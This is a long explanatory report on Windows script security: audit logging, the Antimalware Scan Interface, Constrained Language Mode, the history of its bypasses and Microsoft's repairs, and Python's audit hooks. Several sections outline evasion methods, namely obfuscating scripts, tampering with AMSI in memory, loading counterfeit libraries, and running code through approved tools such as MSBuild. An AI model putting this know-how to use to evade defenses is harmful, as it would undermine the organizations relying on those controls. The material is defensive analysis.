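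Some features are blocked without exception. In 2018 Microsoft disabled the ScheduledJob module on locked-down machines because of a security flaw in how it restored saved data. Administrators who used it had to move their jobs to the Windows Task Scheduler or a newer module.

### Finding the problems before enforcement

Microsoft acknowledges that it can be hard to see why a script fails in Constrained Language Mode. The error may come from a module several steps away from the command the user ran. PowerShell 7.4 introduced an audit-mode log to help diagnose these failures. According to Microsoft's *PowerShell 7.4 General Availability* (2023), in audit mode PowerShell runs the script in Full Language mode and records an event wherever enforcement would have made a difference.

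Every line of the six-line script would work, and the log would contain entries for the last three. The administrator could then replace those lines or have the script signed before users saw any errors. Another Microsoft page confusingly describes the same feature as running the script in Constrained Language Mode "without errors", but the script finishes under either description.

*v7.4.1 Release of PowerShell* lists fixes for four regressions that the first version of the audit logging had introduced. The change behind them, GitHub's *Fix four issues for the WDAC logging feature*, mentions two calls that behave differently in the real constrained mode but that the audit feature had not covered. A clean log from version 7.4.0 was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared. Any such log also covers only the code that ran during the trial, so a month-long audit will probably reveal nothing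 about a section of a script that runs once a year.

Windows still comes with PowerShell 5.1, which doesn't have this logging. *PowerShell 7 is coming to Windows* (Helmick, 2026) announced that the next release of Windows will include version 7, but that 5.1 will continue to run existing scripts, scheduled tasks and services. *The next version of Windows will be the first to ship with PowerShell 7* (Bowden, 2026) reported that Microsoft has deprecated 5.1, so that version seems unlikely to gain the logging.

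To get the detailed log, an administrator therefore has to run older scripts in a newer version of PowerShell. Many scripts work in both versions, but some need changes, so a failure during the trial may not be caused by the constrained mode. Scheduled tasks and services may be especially hard to test because they often run under SYSTEM, a powerful built-in Windows account. As of November 2026, Microsoft was still working on support for that account in the package it plans to include with Windows.

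## What does the Antimalware Scan Interface see, and when?

The Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which Microsoft announced for Windows 10 in June 2015, lets antivirus software check code for malicious content just before the code runs. Application control and Constrained Language Mode don't look for malicious content.

### Why scripts were hard to scan

Before AMSI, antivirus software mostly checked files as programs opened them, looking for patterns from known malware. Some malicious scripts were never saved as files, because an attacker typed them in or had PowerShell download them straight into memory. Others were on disk, but their authors had obfuscated (disguised) the text so that it no longer matched a pattern. Microsoft's *Advances in Scripting Security and Protection in Windows 10 and PowerShell v5* (2015) explained that antivirus software could recover the real script only by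 emulating the scripting language.

Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes how malware authors evaded antivirus software. If an antivirus pattern matched a command, they split the command into pieces of text that the script joined as it ran. When antivirus makers updated their software to join the pieces, malware authors encoded the command in Base64, which represents data as ordinary letters and digits. Most antivirus makers then added a decoder, so malware authors scrambled the text with a simple mathematical operation, which was generally more than antivirus software would emulate.

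Antivirus makers could still write patterns that detect the disguise itself, and Microsoft says most of their patterns for script malware did this. But harmless scripts use some of the same techniques, so a broad pattern causes false alarms. In Microsoft's example, a short script downloads a web page and runs some of its content, but the script looks too ordinary to block.

An obfuscated script deobfuscates itself as it runs, so the interpreter doesn't have to emulate anything. With AMSI, the interpreter passes the resulting code to the antivirus software before running it.

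### One scan from start to verdict

In a scan, a program submits content to a Windows library called amsi.dll, which passes it to a provider, the component of the antivirus software that judges it. For example, when a user runs a script in PowerShell on a machine with Microsoft Defender, PowerShell submits the content and Defender's provider judges it.

PowerShell loads amsi.dll and calls AmsiInitialize to set up the connection, then AmsiOpenSession to start a session. It submits the script with AmsiScanBuffer, which takes a block of memory, or AmsiScanString, which takes text. According to Microsoft's *AmsiScanBuffer function (amsi.h)*, the program also supplies a name for the content, such as a file name or web address. Astle and Graeber note in *Better know a data source* that this name is blank for content that exists only in memory.

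The library passes the content to Defender's provider, which returns a number. Zero means the content is known to be good, and 1 means the provider detected nothing. A provider can return a higher number as an estimate of risk. A result of 32,768 or more means malware, and a program can call AmsiResultIsMalware to check for this.

A result from 16,384 to 20,479 means that an administrator's policy blocks the content, even if it isn't malware. These numbers are below the malware threshold, so a program has to check for them as well. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint uses AMSI for some of its rules on what scripts may do, according to text/plain's *Defensive Technology*, a post by an employee who works on Defender.

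Sessions let the provider link several scans. For example, a user might type five commands, none of which looks suspicious alone. If PowerShell submits them in one session, the provider can recognize them as parts of one attack. Sessions are optional, and without one the provider doesn't have this link between scans.

When the verdict is malware, PowerShell refuses to run the code. As with App Control, the program that requested the scan has to act on the verdict. Kaspersky's *About protection using Antimalware Scan Interface* says that Kaspersky's antivirus software only detects the threat and notifies the program, which then has to prevent the malicious action. The software may also decline a scan request if a program sends too many in a given period. Other antivirus products may take action themselves before they return the verdict.

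### A harmless script in disguise

This PowerShell script builds a command from two pieces of text, then runs it:

```
$first = "Get-"
$second = "Date"
Invoke-Expression ($first + $second)
```

The command, Get-Date, displays the date and time. Suppose that an antivirus product treated the text "Get-Date" as a sign of malware.

| Moment | What the antivirus software receives | Does it contain "Get-Date"? |
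|---|---|---|
| A program opens the file | The three lines | No |
| PowerShell is about to run the script | The three lines, through AMSI | No |
| Invoke-Expression is about to run the joined text | `Get-Date`, through AMSI | Yes |

A file scanner and the first AMSI scan would both miss the command. The later scan would catch it because, according to Microsoft's *PowerShell ♥ the Blue Team* (2015), PowerShell makes additional calls to AMSI for code that a script creates as it runs. By then PowerShell would already have run the first two lines. They are harmless here, but AMSI can't undo anything a script did before it reached the blocked code.

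More layers of disguise would not prevent detection. If the command had been encoded in Base64 and then scrambled, the script would still have to reverse both steps before calling Invoke-Expression, because PowerShell can run only valid PowerShell code. PowerShell then submits the resulting plain code for scanning.

However, this argument applies only to text that PowerShell runs as code. If the last line used Write-Output instead of Invoke-Expression, the script would print "Get-Date" and PowerShell would never submit the joined text. A malicious script can use joined text without running it, for instance as the name of something to access. In *PowerPeeler*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that PowerShell submits the script's text but not the results of expressions within it. They give an example of a word that almost all major antivirus products detect, but miss when a script builds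 it from two halves. They say malware has exploited this weakness heavily.

PowerShell 7.3 also sends AMSI every call that a script makes to a .NET method, according to Microsoft's *What's New in PowerShell 7.3*. This should help when a script passes text joined from pieces to such a call.

### Which programs submit content

Any program can call AMSI, and the Windows components that call it submit different things. The table is based mainly on Astle and Graeber's list, with additions from Microsoft's documentation.

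| Component | What it submits |
|---|---|
| PowerShell | Scripts, typed commands and code created while a script runs |
| VBScript and JScript, including scripts run by wscript.exe and cscript.exe | A record of the script's operations |
| Macros in Office documents | A record of the macro's operations |
| .NET Framework 4.8 or later | Compiled .NET code, including code that exists only in memory |
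| Windows Management Instrumentation, a system for managing and monitoring Windows | A record of the requested operations |
| Volume Shadow Copy Service, which makes backup snapshots | Attempts to delete or resize snapshots |
| User Account Control, which asks users to confirm administrator access | Information about the program or installer that needs the access |
| Exchange Server and SharePoint Server | Web requests or parts of them |

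Office macros show why a record of operations can be more useful than the text. Microsoft connected Office macros to AMSI in 2018. While a macro runs, Office logs its calls to Windows functions, COM objects and the macro language's own functions, and the data passed to them. The log has a fixed size, so new entries eventually replace old ones. If the macro attempts a high-risk operation, Office pauses it and submits the log. If the verdict is malware, Office closes the session.

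The log contains the calls the macro makes, so disguising the macro's text doesn't hide them. But a macro triggers a scan only if it attempts one of the high-risk operations. Similarly, text/plain says that wscript.exe and cscript.exe may call AMSI only if a script creates a potentially dangerous object. Developers choose these triggers to limit the effect on performance. Web browsers don't call AMSI for the JavaScript on web pages, because they run it in a sandbox that keeps it away from the user's files.

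When one component creates code that another runs, both may submit code to AMSI. Astle and Graeber tested a malicious PowerShell script that compiled new .NET code in memory, after replacing its payload with instructions that did nothing. PowerShell submitted the script's text and .NET then submitted the compiled code, but Defender, the AMSI provider, detected neither. Because the payload had been replaced, the result is weak evidence about Defender's accuracy, but it shows that submitting code to AMSI does not guarantee detection.

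In 2025 Microsoft expanded the use of AMSI in SharePoint Server, which organizations use to share documents. In July, during attacks on a SharePoint flaw, Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) told customers to install the security updates and make sure that AMSI was on. It also recommended "Full Mode", which scans the whole body of each web request, where that was available. Microsoft said that AMSI and Defender together would stop unauthenticated attackers from exploiting the flaw.

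Microsoft turned AMSI on by default in SharePoint in 2023, and the September 2025 update enabled it for all web applications. According to Gossner (2025), in *New Security Features released with September 2025 CU for all supported SharePoint*, the update also added a command for testing whether AMSI and Defender work properly. Full Mode became the default in SharePoint Server Subscription Edition, the only edition that can scan request bodies.

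As of June 2026, Microsoft said that AMSI "doesn't currently support Python or Perl". Nothing in AMSI's design prevents an interpreter's developers from adding calls to AMSI, and there has been a proposal to connect Python to it.

### How scanning differs from approval

A scan checks a script's content, not whether anyone approved it, so a harmless unapproved script will usually pass. New malware may pass too, because "not detected" means only that the provider didn't recognize a threat. Antimalware software can also mistakenly block an approved script that an organization needs.

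The scan also takes place inside the program that requested it. Microsoft's *Developer audience, and sample code* says that the antivirus provider must be a DLL that runs in the calling program's process. The provider that scans a PowerShell script therefore runs in the same process as the script. Code that gains enough control over that process can interfere with later scans, and attackers have found many ways to tamper with AMSI.

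text/plain points out that most of these techniques require an attacker to have partly compromised the computer already, whereas a major aim of AMSI is to stop the attack that gives them access. This defense is reasonable for a malicious email attachment. It helps less against someone who has stolen an employee's account and can already run PowerShell.

User Account Control is an exception because the antivirus component it uses runs in a separate, protected process. Only companies in Microsoft's partner program for antivirus makers can supply that component. For other providers, Microsoft's *Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI)* says that, starting with Windows 10 version 1903, some machines may refuse to load a DLL that has no digital signature.

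### How much malicious PowerShell does scanning catch?

There appears to be no good published measurement of how often AMSI and a commercial antivirus product together stop malicious scripts. The closest evidence is *AMSI-Based Detection of Malicious PowerShell Code Using Contextual Embeddings* (2019), in which Hendler, Kels and Rubin trained 12 experimental detectors on PowerShell code that AMSI had collected at a large antivirus company.

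The researchers collected malicious examples by running known malware on isolated machines. The harmless examples came from company computers that had shown no sign of malicious activity for 30 days. They removed duplicates and near-duplicates, because a detector tested on code it was trained on would look better than it was. This left 5,383 malicious examples and 111,593 harmless ones. They trained the detectors on code from May to July 2018 and tested them on code from August to October.

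The best detector caught 89.4% of the 1,329 malicious examples in the test while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of the 8,807 harmless ones. The simplest detectors, which counted short sequences of words or characters, caught about 65% at the same rate of false alarms.

Newer code was harder to detect. One of the simple detectors caught 89.8% of held-out malicious examples from the training months, but only 64.3% of those from the later months. The best detector fell only from 92.9% to 89.4%. Hendler and colleagues expected some decline because the code came from a different period, but say they may also have tuned the detectors too closely to the earlier examples. They consider their test results a lower bound, since a detector in normal use would also scan code it had been trained on.

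The limit on false alarms matters because PowerShell generates so many scans. The company recorded about 374 million AMSI scans of PowerShell code in one week. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would raise about 374,000 false alarms. The real number could be much lower, because many scans repeat the same code and the company could exclude code it knew to be harmless. Even so, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would be unusable.

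The study gives better evidence that the data from AMSI is valuable. The company also logged the command lines used to start PowerShell, but a command line may contain only a script's name, while AMSI receives the script itself. The word "function", a sign of more complex code, appeared in almost 39% of the AMSI scans but only 0.14% of the command lines.

Disguising malicious code sometimes made it easier to detect. A detector that examined individual characters caught 29 malicious examples that a word-based detector had missed, and 16 of those oddly mixed capital and small letters. PowerShell ignores case, so the malware still worked, but few people write commands that way. The best detector used both words and characters.

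These figures measure the detectors, not AMSI, which only delivers the content. They cover malware from 2018 that the company already knew about. The company began using the best detector in April 2019, which gave attackers a reason to look for ways around it.

### Keeping a record of what ran

Antivirus software will miss some malicious scripts, so investigators need a record of what PowerShell ran. In 2015 Microsoft introduced script block logging to provide one. A script block is a unit of PowerShell code, such as a typed command, a function or a whole script. When an administrator turns the feature on, PowerShell records the text of each block in the Windows event log, as event 4104, before running it.

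For the Get-Date script, the log would contain one entry with the original three lines and another with `Get-Date`. With the second entry, an investigator doesn't have to work out what the script did. Microsoft demonstrated this in 2015 with a script that unscrambled a short command and ran it. The log had four entries: the function that did the unscrambling, the line that used it on the scrambled text, the call to Invoke-Expression and the unscrambled command.

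PowerShell's log has the same limitation as AMSI. It contains the text of each script block but not necessarily the results of expressions within it. A familiar command in the log can also be misleading, because the script may have defined its own function with that name. PowerShell logs that definition too, but the investigator has to notice it.

The App Control log's "blocked" events include scripts that PowerShell ran in Constrained Language Mode. Script block logging would show the text of such a script in event 4104, but not which lines failed. To find those lines, an investigator could use transcription, another PowerShell feature, which records commands and their output much as they appeared on the screen.

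Microsoft says few organizations think of turning on script block logging until after an attack. PowerShell therefore automatically logs blocks that contain content common in malicious scripts, unless an administrator has explicitly disabled the feature. Microsoft calls this a "record of last resort". When an administrator turns on full logging, PowerShell by default records each block only the first time it uses it. Administrators can have PowerShell log when each block starts and finishes, but this can produce an enormous number of events.

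PowerShell 5.1 and PowerShell 7 write to different logs and have separate settings. Microsoft's *about_Logging_Windows* says that an administrator must register PowerShell 7 with the Windows event system before PowerShell 7 can write events. An organization that set up logging only for 5.1 could therefore have no record of scripts run in version 7.

Script block logs can reveal passwords and other secrets that appear in scripts. Windows can encrypt the entries with a public key, while the organization keeps the private key needed to read them on a more secure machine. An attacker can still flood the log with meaningless events until Windows overwrites the earlier evidence, so Microsoft recommends moving the events to another computer as soon as possible.

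## How were these controls bypassed, and what did Microsoft repair?

A bypass is a way to run code that an application control policy should have stopped. Most bypasses of the Windows script controls have exploited a mistaken assumption about software the policy already approved. Microsoft repaired some of them with security updates and left others for administrators to block. It doesn't promise to repair AppLocker bypasses.

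### Approved scripts that ran unapproved input

An approved script can run code that its reviewers never saw if it evaluates input as code. Suppose a company signs a reporting script that accepts a formula and evaluates it as PowerShell code. An employee can enter a sum and get a number, but can also enter other PowerShell code, which the script will run, possibly in Full Language mode. The script's signature stays valid because nobody has changed the file.

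Microsoft signs many of the scripts that come with Windows, and a policy that trusts its signature approves them all. One flawed script could therefore weaken the policy on a very large number of machines.

In June 2017 Microsoft disclosed five vulnerabilities that let an attacker bypass Device Guard, the predecessor of App Control, by injecting code into a PowerShell session. Others followed. The table lists their numbers in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

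| Vulnerability | Disclosed | What the attacker could exploit | Windows versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-0173 and CVE-2017-0215 | June 2017 | Code injection into a PowerShell session | Windows 10 version 1607, Server 2016 |
| CVE-2017-0216 | June 2017 | Code injection into a trusted PowerShell process | Windows 10, Server 2016 |
| CVE-2017-0218 and CVE-2017-0219 | June 2017 | Code injection into a PowerShell session | The first release of Windows 10, versions 1511 and 1607, Server 2016 |
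| CVE-2017-8746 | 2017 | The way PowerShell exposes functions and processes a user's code | Windows 10 versions 1607 and 1703, Server 2016 |
| CVE-2017-8715 | October 2017 | The way Device Guard handles PowerShell sessions | The first release of Windows 10, versions 1511, 1607 and 1703, Server 2016 |
| CVE-2018-8201 and CVE-2018-8221 | 2018 | Code injection into a trusted PowerShell process | Windows 10, Server 2016, Server versions 1709 and 1803 |

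The public records are brief. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2017-0218 Detail* lists the five June vulnerabilities together but doesn't explain how they differ. Tenable's *CVE-2017-8746* is the most specific, because it identifies both the exposed functions and the user's code as the problem. CVE-2017-8715 reportedly bypassed the fix for CVE-2017-0218, but NVD's *CVE-2017-8715 Detail* (2017) mentions only the handling of PowerShell sessions.

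Microsoft could have corrected each flawed script as researchers found it, but another script with the same weakness would have given an attacker the same access. It therefore also restricted PowerShell itself. The records don't match each vulnerability to a restriction, but Microsoft explains the risk behind each one. These four are typical:

| Risk | General restriction |
|---|---|
| An approved script builds a module from code that someone else supplied | PowerShell runs the supplied code in Constrained Language Mode |
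| An unapproved module inside an approved one exposes the approved module's dangerous functions | PowerShell reports an error when the inner module tries to export functions |
| A module that doesn't list its public functions exposes all of them | PowerShell stops exporting functions automatically between approved and unapproved code |
| An unapproved script changes variables that approved commands depend on | PowerShell doesn't let the script make its variables visible everywhere |

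A general restriction also protects scripts whose flaws nobody has found yet. For example, if the reporting script evaluates the employee's formula with Invoke-Expression, PowerShell now runs the formula in Constrained Language Mode. This restriction wouldn't help if the script passed the formula to the C# compiler, because approved scripts are allowed to compile code.

The restrictions didn't end the problem. FortiGuard, a security research service, gives the two vulnerabilities from 2018 the same description as CVE-2017-0216 in its database, and Microsoft was still closing gaps in Constrained Language Mode in November 2026. One reason is that approved and unapproved PowerShell code run in the same process and share functions, variables and objects. Each of these is a possible route from one to the other, so PowerShell's developers have to find and guard them all.

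### Old versions that are still signed

A repair usually produces a new version of a file, but the old version's signature remains valid. An attacker who has kept a copy of a vulnerable script can bring it to a fully updated machine. If the policy trusts the signer, PowerShell runs the vulnerable script in Full Language mode.

For programs, administrators can deal with this by setting a minimum version in a publisher rule. For BGInfo, a tool that displays system information on the desktop, the minimum can be version 4.22, in which Microsoft fixed a security flaw, according to the technology news site iGuRu.

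A script is plain text and has no standard version field that Windows could check against a minimum. Suppose a company has signed six versions of a script and discovers that the first five have a serious flaw. All six signatures are still valid. If administrators stop trusting the certificate, they also block the good version and every other script the company signed with it. To block only the bad versions, they need the hash of each one. If the company also made variants for particular customers, each variant has its own hash, and an attacker needs only one that the administrators missed.

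Attackers can't create more bad signed copies by editing the script, since any edit to its code would invalidate the signature. The list of bad copies is therefore finite, but often only the publisher can compile it. An organization that approves scripts by hash rather than by signature only needs to remove the old hashes.

Drivers pose a similar problem. An attacker can install a genuine signed driver that has a known vulnerability and use it to take control of the machine. Microsoft maintains a list of vulnerable drivers and distributes additions with Windows updates, so each organization doesn't have to track them all itself. For example, Microsoft's *May 13, 2025—KB5058411 (OS Build 26100.4061) for Windows Server* (2025) included additions for Windows Server 2025.

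The most important old version was PowerShell 2.0, which came with Windows 7 and predates both Constrained Language Mode and AMSI, so an attacker who could start it avoided both. Microsoft declared it obsolete in 2017 but kept it as an optional component. According to heise online's *PowerShell 2.0 removed from Windows 11 and Windows Server from August 2025*, older versions of Exchange Server, SQL Server and SharePoint still relied on it.

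Microsoft removed PowerShell 2.0 from Windows 11 version 24H2 in August 2025 and from Windows Server 2025 the following month. If a script or scheduled task requests version 2.0 on an updated machine, Windows starts version 5.1 instead, as Microsoft's *PowerShell 2.0 removal from Windows* (2025) explains. For most organizations, this is a better repair than a blocking rule because it needs no maintenance and most old scripts still run. However, the removal doesn't cover earlier releases of Windows, and administrators can still reinstall PowerShell 2.0 using a download that Microsoft offers as a last resort.

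### Approved programs that contain another interpreter

An administrator may approve a program without realizing that it can run code from a file. For example, programmers use Microsoft's MSBuild to turn source code into finished software, and its project files can contain code that MSBuild compiles and runs during the build. A policy that approves everything Microsoft has signed approves MSBuild, and App Control does not check the project file as a script.

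Microsoft publishes a list of programs that it recommends blocking for this reason, unless an organization needs them. Security researchers helped compile it. BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) reproduced the May 2022 edition. Another copy, on iGuRu's site, contains about 40 entries. They include interactive interpreters for C# and F#, the components that run Linux inside Windows, and debuggers, which can alter other running programs.

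The copy also includes cscript.exe and wscript.exe, even though these hosts won't run unapproved scripts. An organization that doesn't use them can block them instead of relying on them to enforce the policy. The library that contains the PowerShell engine is also included, presumably because another program could load an old version that lacks later repairs.

Several government agencies recommend this kind of blocking. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) advised organizations to test the rules and apply them to programs they don't use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Disable or Restrict Microsoft Build Engine (MSBuild.exe) (CM0130)* gives instructions for restricting MSBuild with AppLocker or App Control.

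Like any blocklist, the list can include a program only after someone discovers that it can be used to bypass the controls. An organization must also update its own policy when Microsoft adds an entry. Software developers who need MSBuild or a debugger every day can't use the whole list on their machines, which often have access to valuable code.

The published rules can also contain mistakes. Varonis' *Copy-Paste Pitfalls* (2025) described one that set the highest blocked version number slightly too low. An attacker could have raised a blocked program's version number above the limit, but this would have invalidated the program's signature, so a rule allowing only signed programs would still have stopped it. Microsoft corrected its documentation after Varonis reported the error.

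Varonis describes the list as covering Microsoft-signed programs that attackers can use to run code. That description excludes interpreters from other companies, and Python does not appear in iGuRu's copy of the list. An administrator who has applied every recommended rule therefore still has to decide how to handle Python.

### Tampering with AMSI from inside the process

AMSI scans a script inside the process that runs it, so malicious code in control of that process can interfere with the scans. Gallagher's *AMSI bypasses remain tricks of the malware trade* analyzes attempts to bypass AMSI that the security company Sophos detected over 90 days between February and May 2021. More than 98% tampered with the AMSI library in a program's memory, so that later scans failed. About 1% used a method that researcher Matt Graeber published in May 2016, which stops PowerShell from requesting scans.

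These figures are more than five years old. They include only attempts that Sophos detected, so they don't show how successful attacks break down, and Gallagher doesn't give the total number. They also count attempts rather than attackers, so a few automated programs could account for much of the 98%. In one case, a single infected computer tried to spread WannaMine, malware that mines cryptocurrency, to other machines on its network. At the peak, Sophos saw more than 300 attempts a day on each protected machine that supplied AMSI data.

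Microsoft and antivirus companies have responded to particular bypass techniques. In 2016 researcher Cornelis de Plaa showed that PowerShell could be made to load a counterfeit AMSI library that did nothing. Microsoft then changed PowerShell so that it crashes if the library lacks the expected functions. An attacker can still make a counterfeit, but it must include those functions. Antivirus products now widely detect Graeber's method, so attackers disguise it.

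Constrained Language Mode makes it harder for PowerShell code to tamper with memory, because the code usually needs .NET or Windows functions to do so, and the mode blocks most access to them. But a compiled program could still tamper with memory if the application control policy allowed it to run.

Attackers can also avoid AMSI altogether. Gallagher describes some who brought their own copy of Node.js, which didn't submit scripts to AMSI, or turned Python scripts into standalone programs. The group behind the Ragnar Locker ransomware installed a virtual machine to hide its activity from antivirus software. These methods don't tamper with AMSI, so repairing its library wouldn't stop them. Application control could stop them if the policy doesn't approve the extra software.

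### Failures in Windows itself

Some bypasses work because Windows applies the policy incorrectly. FortiGuard's *Microsoft Device Guard CVE-2017-11899 Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* describes a failure in the check that every signature-based rule depended on, which let an attacker make an unsigned file appear to be signed.

A more recent failure affected AppLocker. In Windows 11 version 24H2, unapproved PowerShell scripts ran in Full Language mode even when an administrator had set up AppLocker's script rules correctly. Patch My PC demonstrated this with a harmless command that prints a word. Constrained Language Mode blocked the command when a user typed it, but not when a script ran it. On the previous version of Windows, the mode blocked it in both cases. Windows Server 2025 had the same problem.

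The cause was that PowerShell had begun to call WldpCanExecuteFile, the newer App Control function, before checking AppLocker. On a machine that used only AppLocker, no App Control policy blocked the script, so the function returned "allowed". PowerShell treated this result as final and never checked AppLocker's rules.

Administrators discovered the problem themselves. Neowin's *Admins find Windows 11 24H2 PowerShell AppLocker/WDAC script enforcement broken for months* traces the first report to a question on Stack Exchange, a technical question-and-answer site. The failure was easy to miss because scripts that should have been restricted ran without errors, so few users would complain.

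Microsoft publicly describes the repair in a single line, "Fallback to AppLocker after WldpCanExecuteFile", which appears among the engine improvements in *What's New in PowerShell 7.5* and in the release notes for versions 7.5.1 and 7.4.10. PowerShell now checks AppLocker after it checks App Control.

Those releases didn't repair PowerShell 5.1, but Patch My PC found that the Windows security update of May 13, 2025 did. Its staff saw scripts run in Constrained Language Mode again on the updated system, because WldpCanExecuteFile now returned "require sandbox" for scripts that AppLocker restricted. Microsoft's release notes for that update, *May 13, 2025—KB5058411 (OS Build 26100.4061)* (2025), don't mention the repair, and neither do the notes for the April preview or the Windows Server version.

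The problem appears to be fixed, but the evidence for PowerShell 5.1 comes from another company's test. The Windows Server update has the same build number, so it probably contains the same repair. An administrator can check by running a harmless unapproved script, which should fail. It makes sense to repeat the test after every major Windows update.

AppLocker and PowerShell had failed to work together before. Microsoft fixed an unusual case in PowerShell 7.2 involving AppLocker policies that contained only deny rules.

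### What Microsoft promises to repair

Microsoft first published its criteria for deciding which Windows vulnerabilities deserve a security update in September 2018, after most of the Device Guard vulnerabilities above. Microsoft intends to repair a flaw if it defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, Microsoft will normally consider a change only for a future version of Windows.

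A security boundary separates code and data with different levels of trust, such as those belonging to two different users. Security features add protection against particular threats. Microsoft intends to fix flaws in some of these features, including App Control, but treats others, including AppLocker, as defense in depth.

According to the criteria, App Control is meant to ensure that only code that conforms to the policy can run, including scripts run by enlightened Windows script hosts. Microsoft doesn't count bypasses that use applications the policy permits or that require administrator rights. The table applies the criteria to the bypasses described above.

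| Bypass | Does Microsoft intend to repair it? |
|---|---|
| PowerShell fails to apply an App Control policy to an unapproved script | Yes, if the flaw is severe enough |
| An approved program such as MSBuild runs unapproved code | No, so administrators must block the program |
| Someone with administrator rights turns App Control off | No |
| AppLocker fails to restrict a script | Not by default |
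| Malicious code tampers with AMSI in its own process | The criteria don't mention AMSI |

How the exception for permitted applications applies to PowerShell is less clear, because PowerShell is itself a permitted application. But App Control's purpose explicitly covers enlightened script hosts, so a failure by PowerShell to enforce the policy should qualify. A flaw in a company's own signed script, or an old signed script that the policy still approves, probably wouldn't.

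Under Microsoft's criteria, one process must not tamper with another without authorization, but code that alters the AMSI library in its own process doesn't cross the boundary between processes. Microsoft also treats a component as a boundary only if it names it as one, so it hasn't committed to repairing this kind of tampering.

The exception for administrator rights is large. Microsoft considers administrators to be in control of a machine's security, since they can disable features and uninstall updates. If an organization gives its users administrator rights, it can't expect Microsoft to treat the ways they bypass App Control as vulnerabilities.

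Microsoft has a policy of not repairing AppLocker bypasses, but its criteria allow exceptions, and the repair for 24H2 shows that it sometimes makes them. The policy is therefore compatible with Microsoft's statement elsewhere that AppLocker will receive only security fixes. Organizations can't count on an exception, which matters because the US Defense Department's security requirements for Windows 11, as reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026), still include AppLocker as an option for allowlisting.

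### Are controls that fail this often worth using?

This history could be read as evidence that the controls don't work. Microsoft disclosed five ways to inject code into PowerShell in a single month and more over the following year. Attackers made AMSI tampering a standard feature of their tools, and AppLocker stopped restricting scripts for months without any announcement. An attacker with a particular target needs only one bypass that the administrator hasn't blocked.

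The other reading is that the controls make attacks more difficult and easier to notice. An attacker who could once run any PowerShell script may now have to find a flawed approved script or install another interpreter, and both can leave evidence. Sophos could count attempts to disable AMSI because they were detectable. Once someone publishes a bypass, other attackers can use it with little effort, but antivirus companies can also learn to recognize it.

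Official guidance favors keeping the controls and adding others. MITRE's *Execution Prevention*, part of a widely used catalog of attack techniques and defenses, recommends application control and blocking Python where nobody needs it, and suggests Constrained Language Mode for PowerShell. *Windows Defender application control*, a design for government systems from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), combines publisher and path rules with Microsoft's block list and turns on Option 19, the App Control setting for .NET applications.

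Australia's Essential Eight, a set of basic security measures with three levels of maturity, requires application control on workstations even at the lowest level. Microsoft notes that, from the second level up, organizations must also apply its recommended block list. Under this guidance, an allowlist without the block list is therefore a useful start but not enough for organizations that need stronger protection.

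This guidance reflects expert judgment, not a measurement of how many attacks the controls prevent. The vulnerability records don't measure that either, since they include reported flaws but not attacks that failed because a script was blocked. A year with many CVEs may mean that the software was weak, or that skilled researchers were examining it closely.

On balance, the evidence supports using the controls but not relying on them alone. They probably work best on a machine that runs a small, stable set of programs, where users don't have administrator rights and someone maintains the block list. They protect a developer's machine with several approved interpreters and build tools much less, because an attacker may not need a vulnerability to bypass them.

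## Can Python report and check the code it runs?

Python 3.8, released in 2019, added two kinds of hook, which are points where an organization can attach its own code. Python notifies an audit hook when it is about to perform certain sensitive operations, such as compiling code or opening a file. The open-code hook lets the organization check a file before Python executes it. Both grew out of Microsoft's work on PowerShell. Standard Python includes no policy for the hooks, so they do nothing until someone writes one.

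### From an AMSI proposal to general hooks

In January 2016, Riccio (2016) proposed on Python's bug tracker that Python submit code to AMSI, as PowerShell does. Steve Dower, a Python core developer who also works at Microsoft, replied the same day that a prototype already existed. It was meant to catch code that never appears on disk in readable form, such as when a one-line command decrypts a file and runs the result.

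Other contributors had doubts. Paul Moore didn't want a scanner to check trusted local scripts or slow down Python's startup. Dower expected official releases to leave scanning off unless an administrator enabled it in the Windows registry. A command-line option to turn it on would be useless, because an attacker would just leave it out. Zachary Ware asked what would stop attackers from bringing their own interpreter without AMSI support. Dower answered that AppLocker could block an interpreter that isn't on the allowlist, so scanning in Python would have depended on application control.

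Moore dropped the objection on condition that the feature imposed no overhead on people who didn't use it, but the proposal stalled anyway. AMSI requires COM, and starting COM in every Python process could have affected existing programs. In September 2016 Dower had no immediate plans to continue and gave up the task.

A year later, Dower (2017) tried a more general approach in *PEP 551*, pointing to PowerShell as a scripting engine that had already dealt with these problems. (A PEP, or Python Enhancement Proposal, is a formal document proposing a change to Python.) Dower planned to add hooks that an organization could connect to the tools it already used. On Windows these might be AMSI, Device Guard or an equivalent of script block logging, and on Linux the system log or the auditing service.

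*Python security transparency* (Edge, 2017) traces the idea to a version of Python that Microsoft had adapted for internal use. This version logged all code when compiling it and refused to load unsigned code. Dower wanted standard Python to contain just enough support for Microsoft to keep these features in a small custom program that starts the interpreter.

PEP 551 originally contained both the design of the hooks and advice on using them securely. Dower later moved the design into a new proposal, *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), which is final and has been part of Python since version 3.8. PEP 551 was withdrawn, and a note at the top refers readers to their own security experts. PEP 551's advice still helps explain what Dower intended, but it isn't official guidance.

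### How an audit hook works

An audit hook is a function that Python calls with the name of an event and some details. For example, when a program changes its working folder, Python raises an event named `os.chdir` and passes the new folder's path to each hook. Python's *Audit events table* lists more than a hundred events. One of them, `shutil.copyfile`, includes the source and destination paths of a file copy, so a hook would receive both if the weight-copying script from earlier sections used Python's standard function for copying files.

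Programmers can add a hook from C or from Python. A C hook can be in place before the interpreter starts, and it applies to the whole process. A Python hook applies only to the current interpreter and runs after the C hooks.

Python has no function for removing or replacing a hook, because malicious code would call that function first. Adding a hook also raises an event, so an existing hook can refuse new ones. Dower put the auditing functions in `sys`, a core module, because an attacker could swap a small separate module for a fake with a single line of code, while a convincing fake of `sys` would take much more work.

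These precautions stop an ordinary command from switching off a hook, but they don't prevent every kind of tampering. According to Python's *sys* documentation, malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from Python. A hook meant for security has to be written in C, and an administrator has to install it before the interpreter starts.

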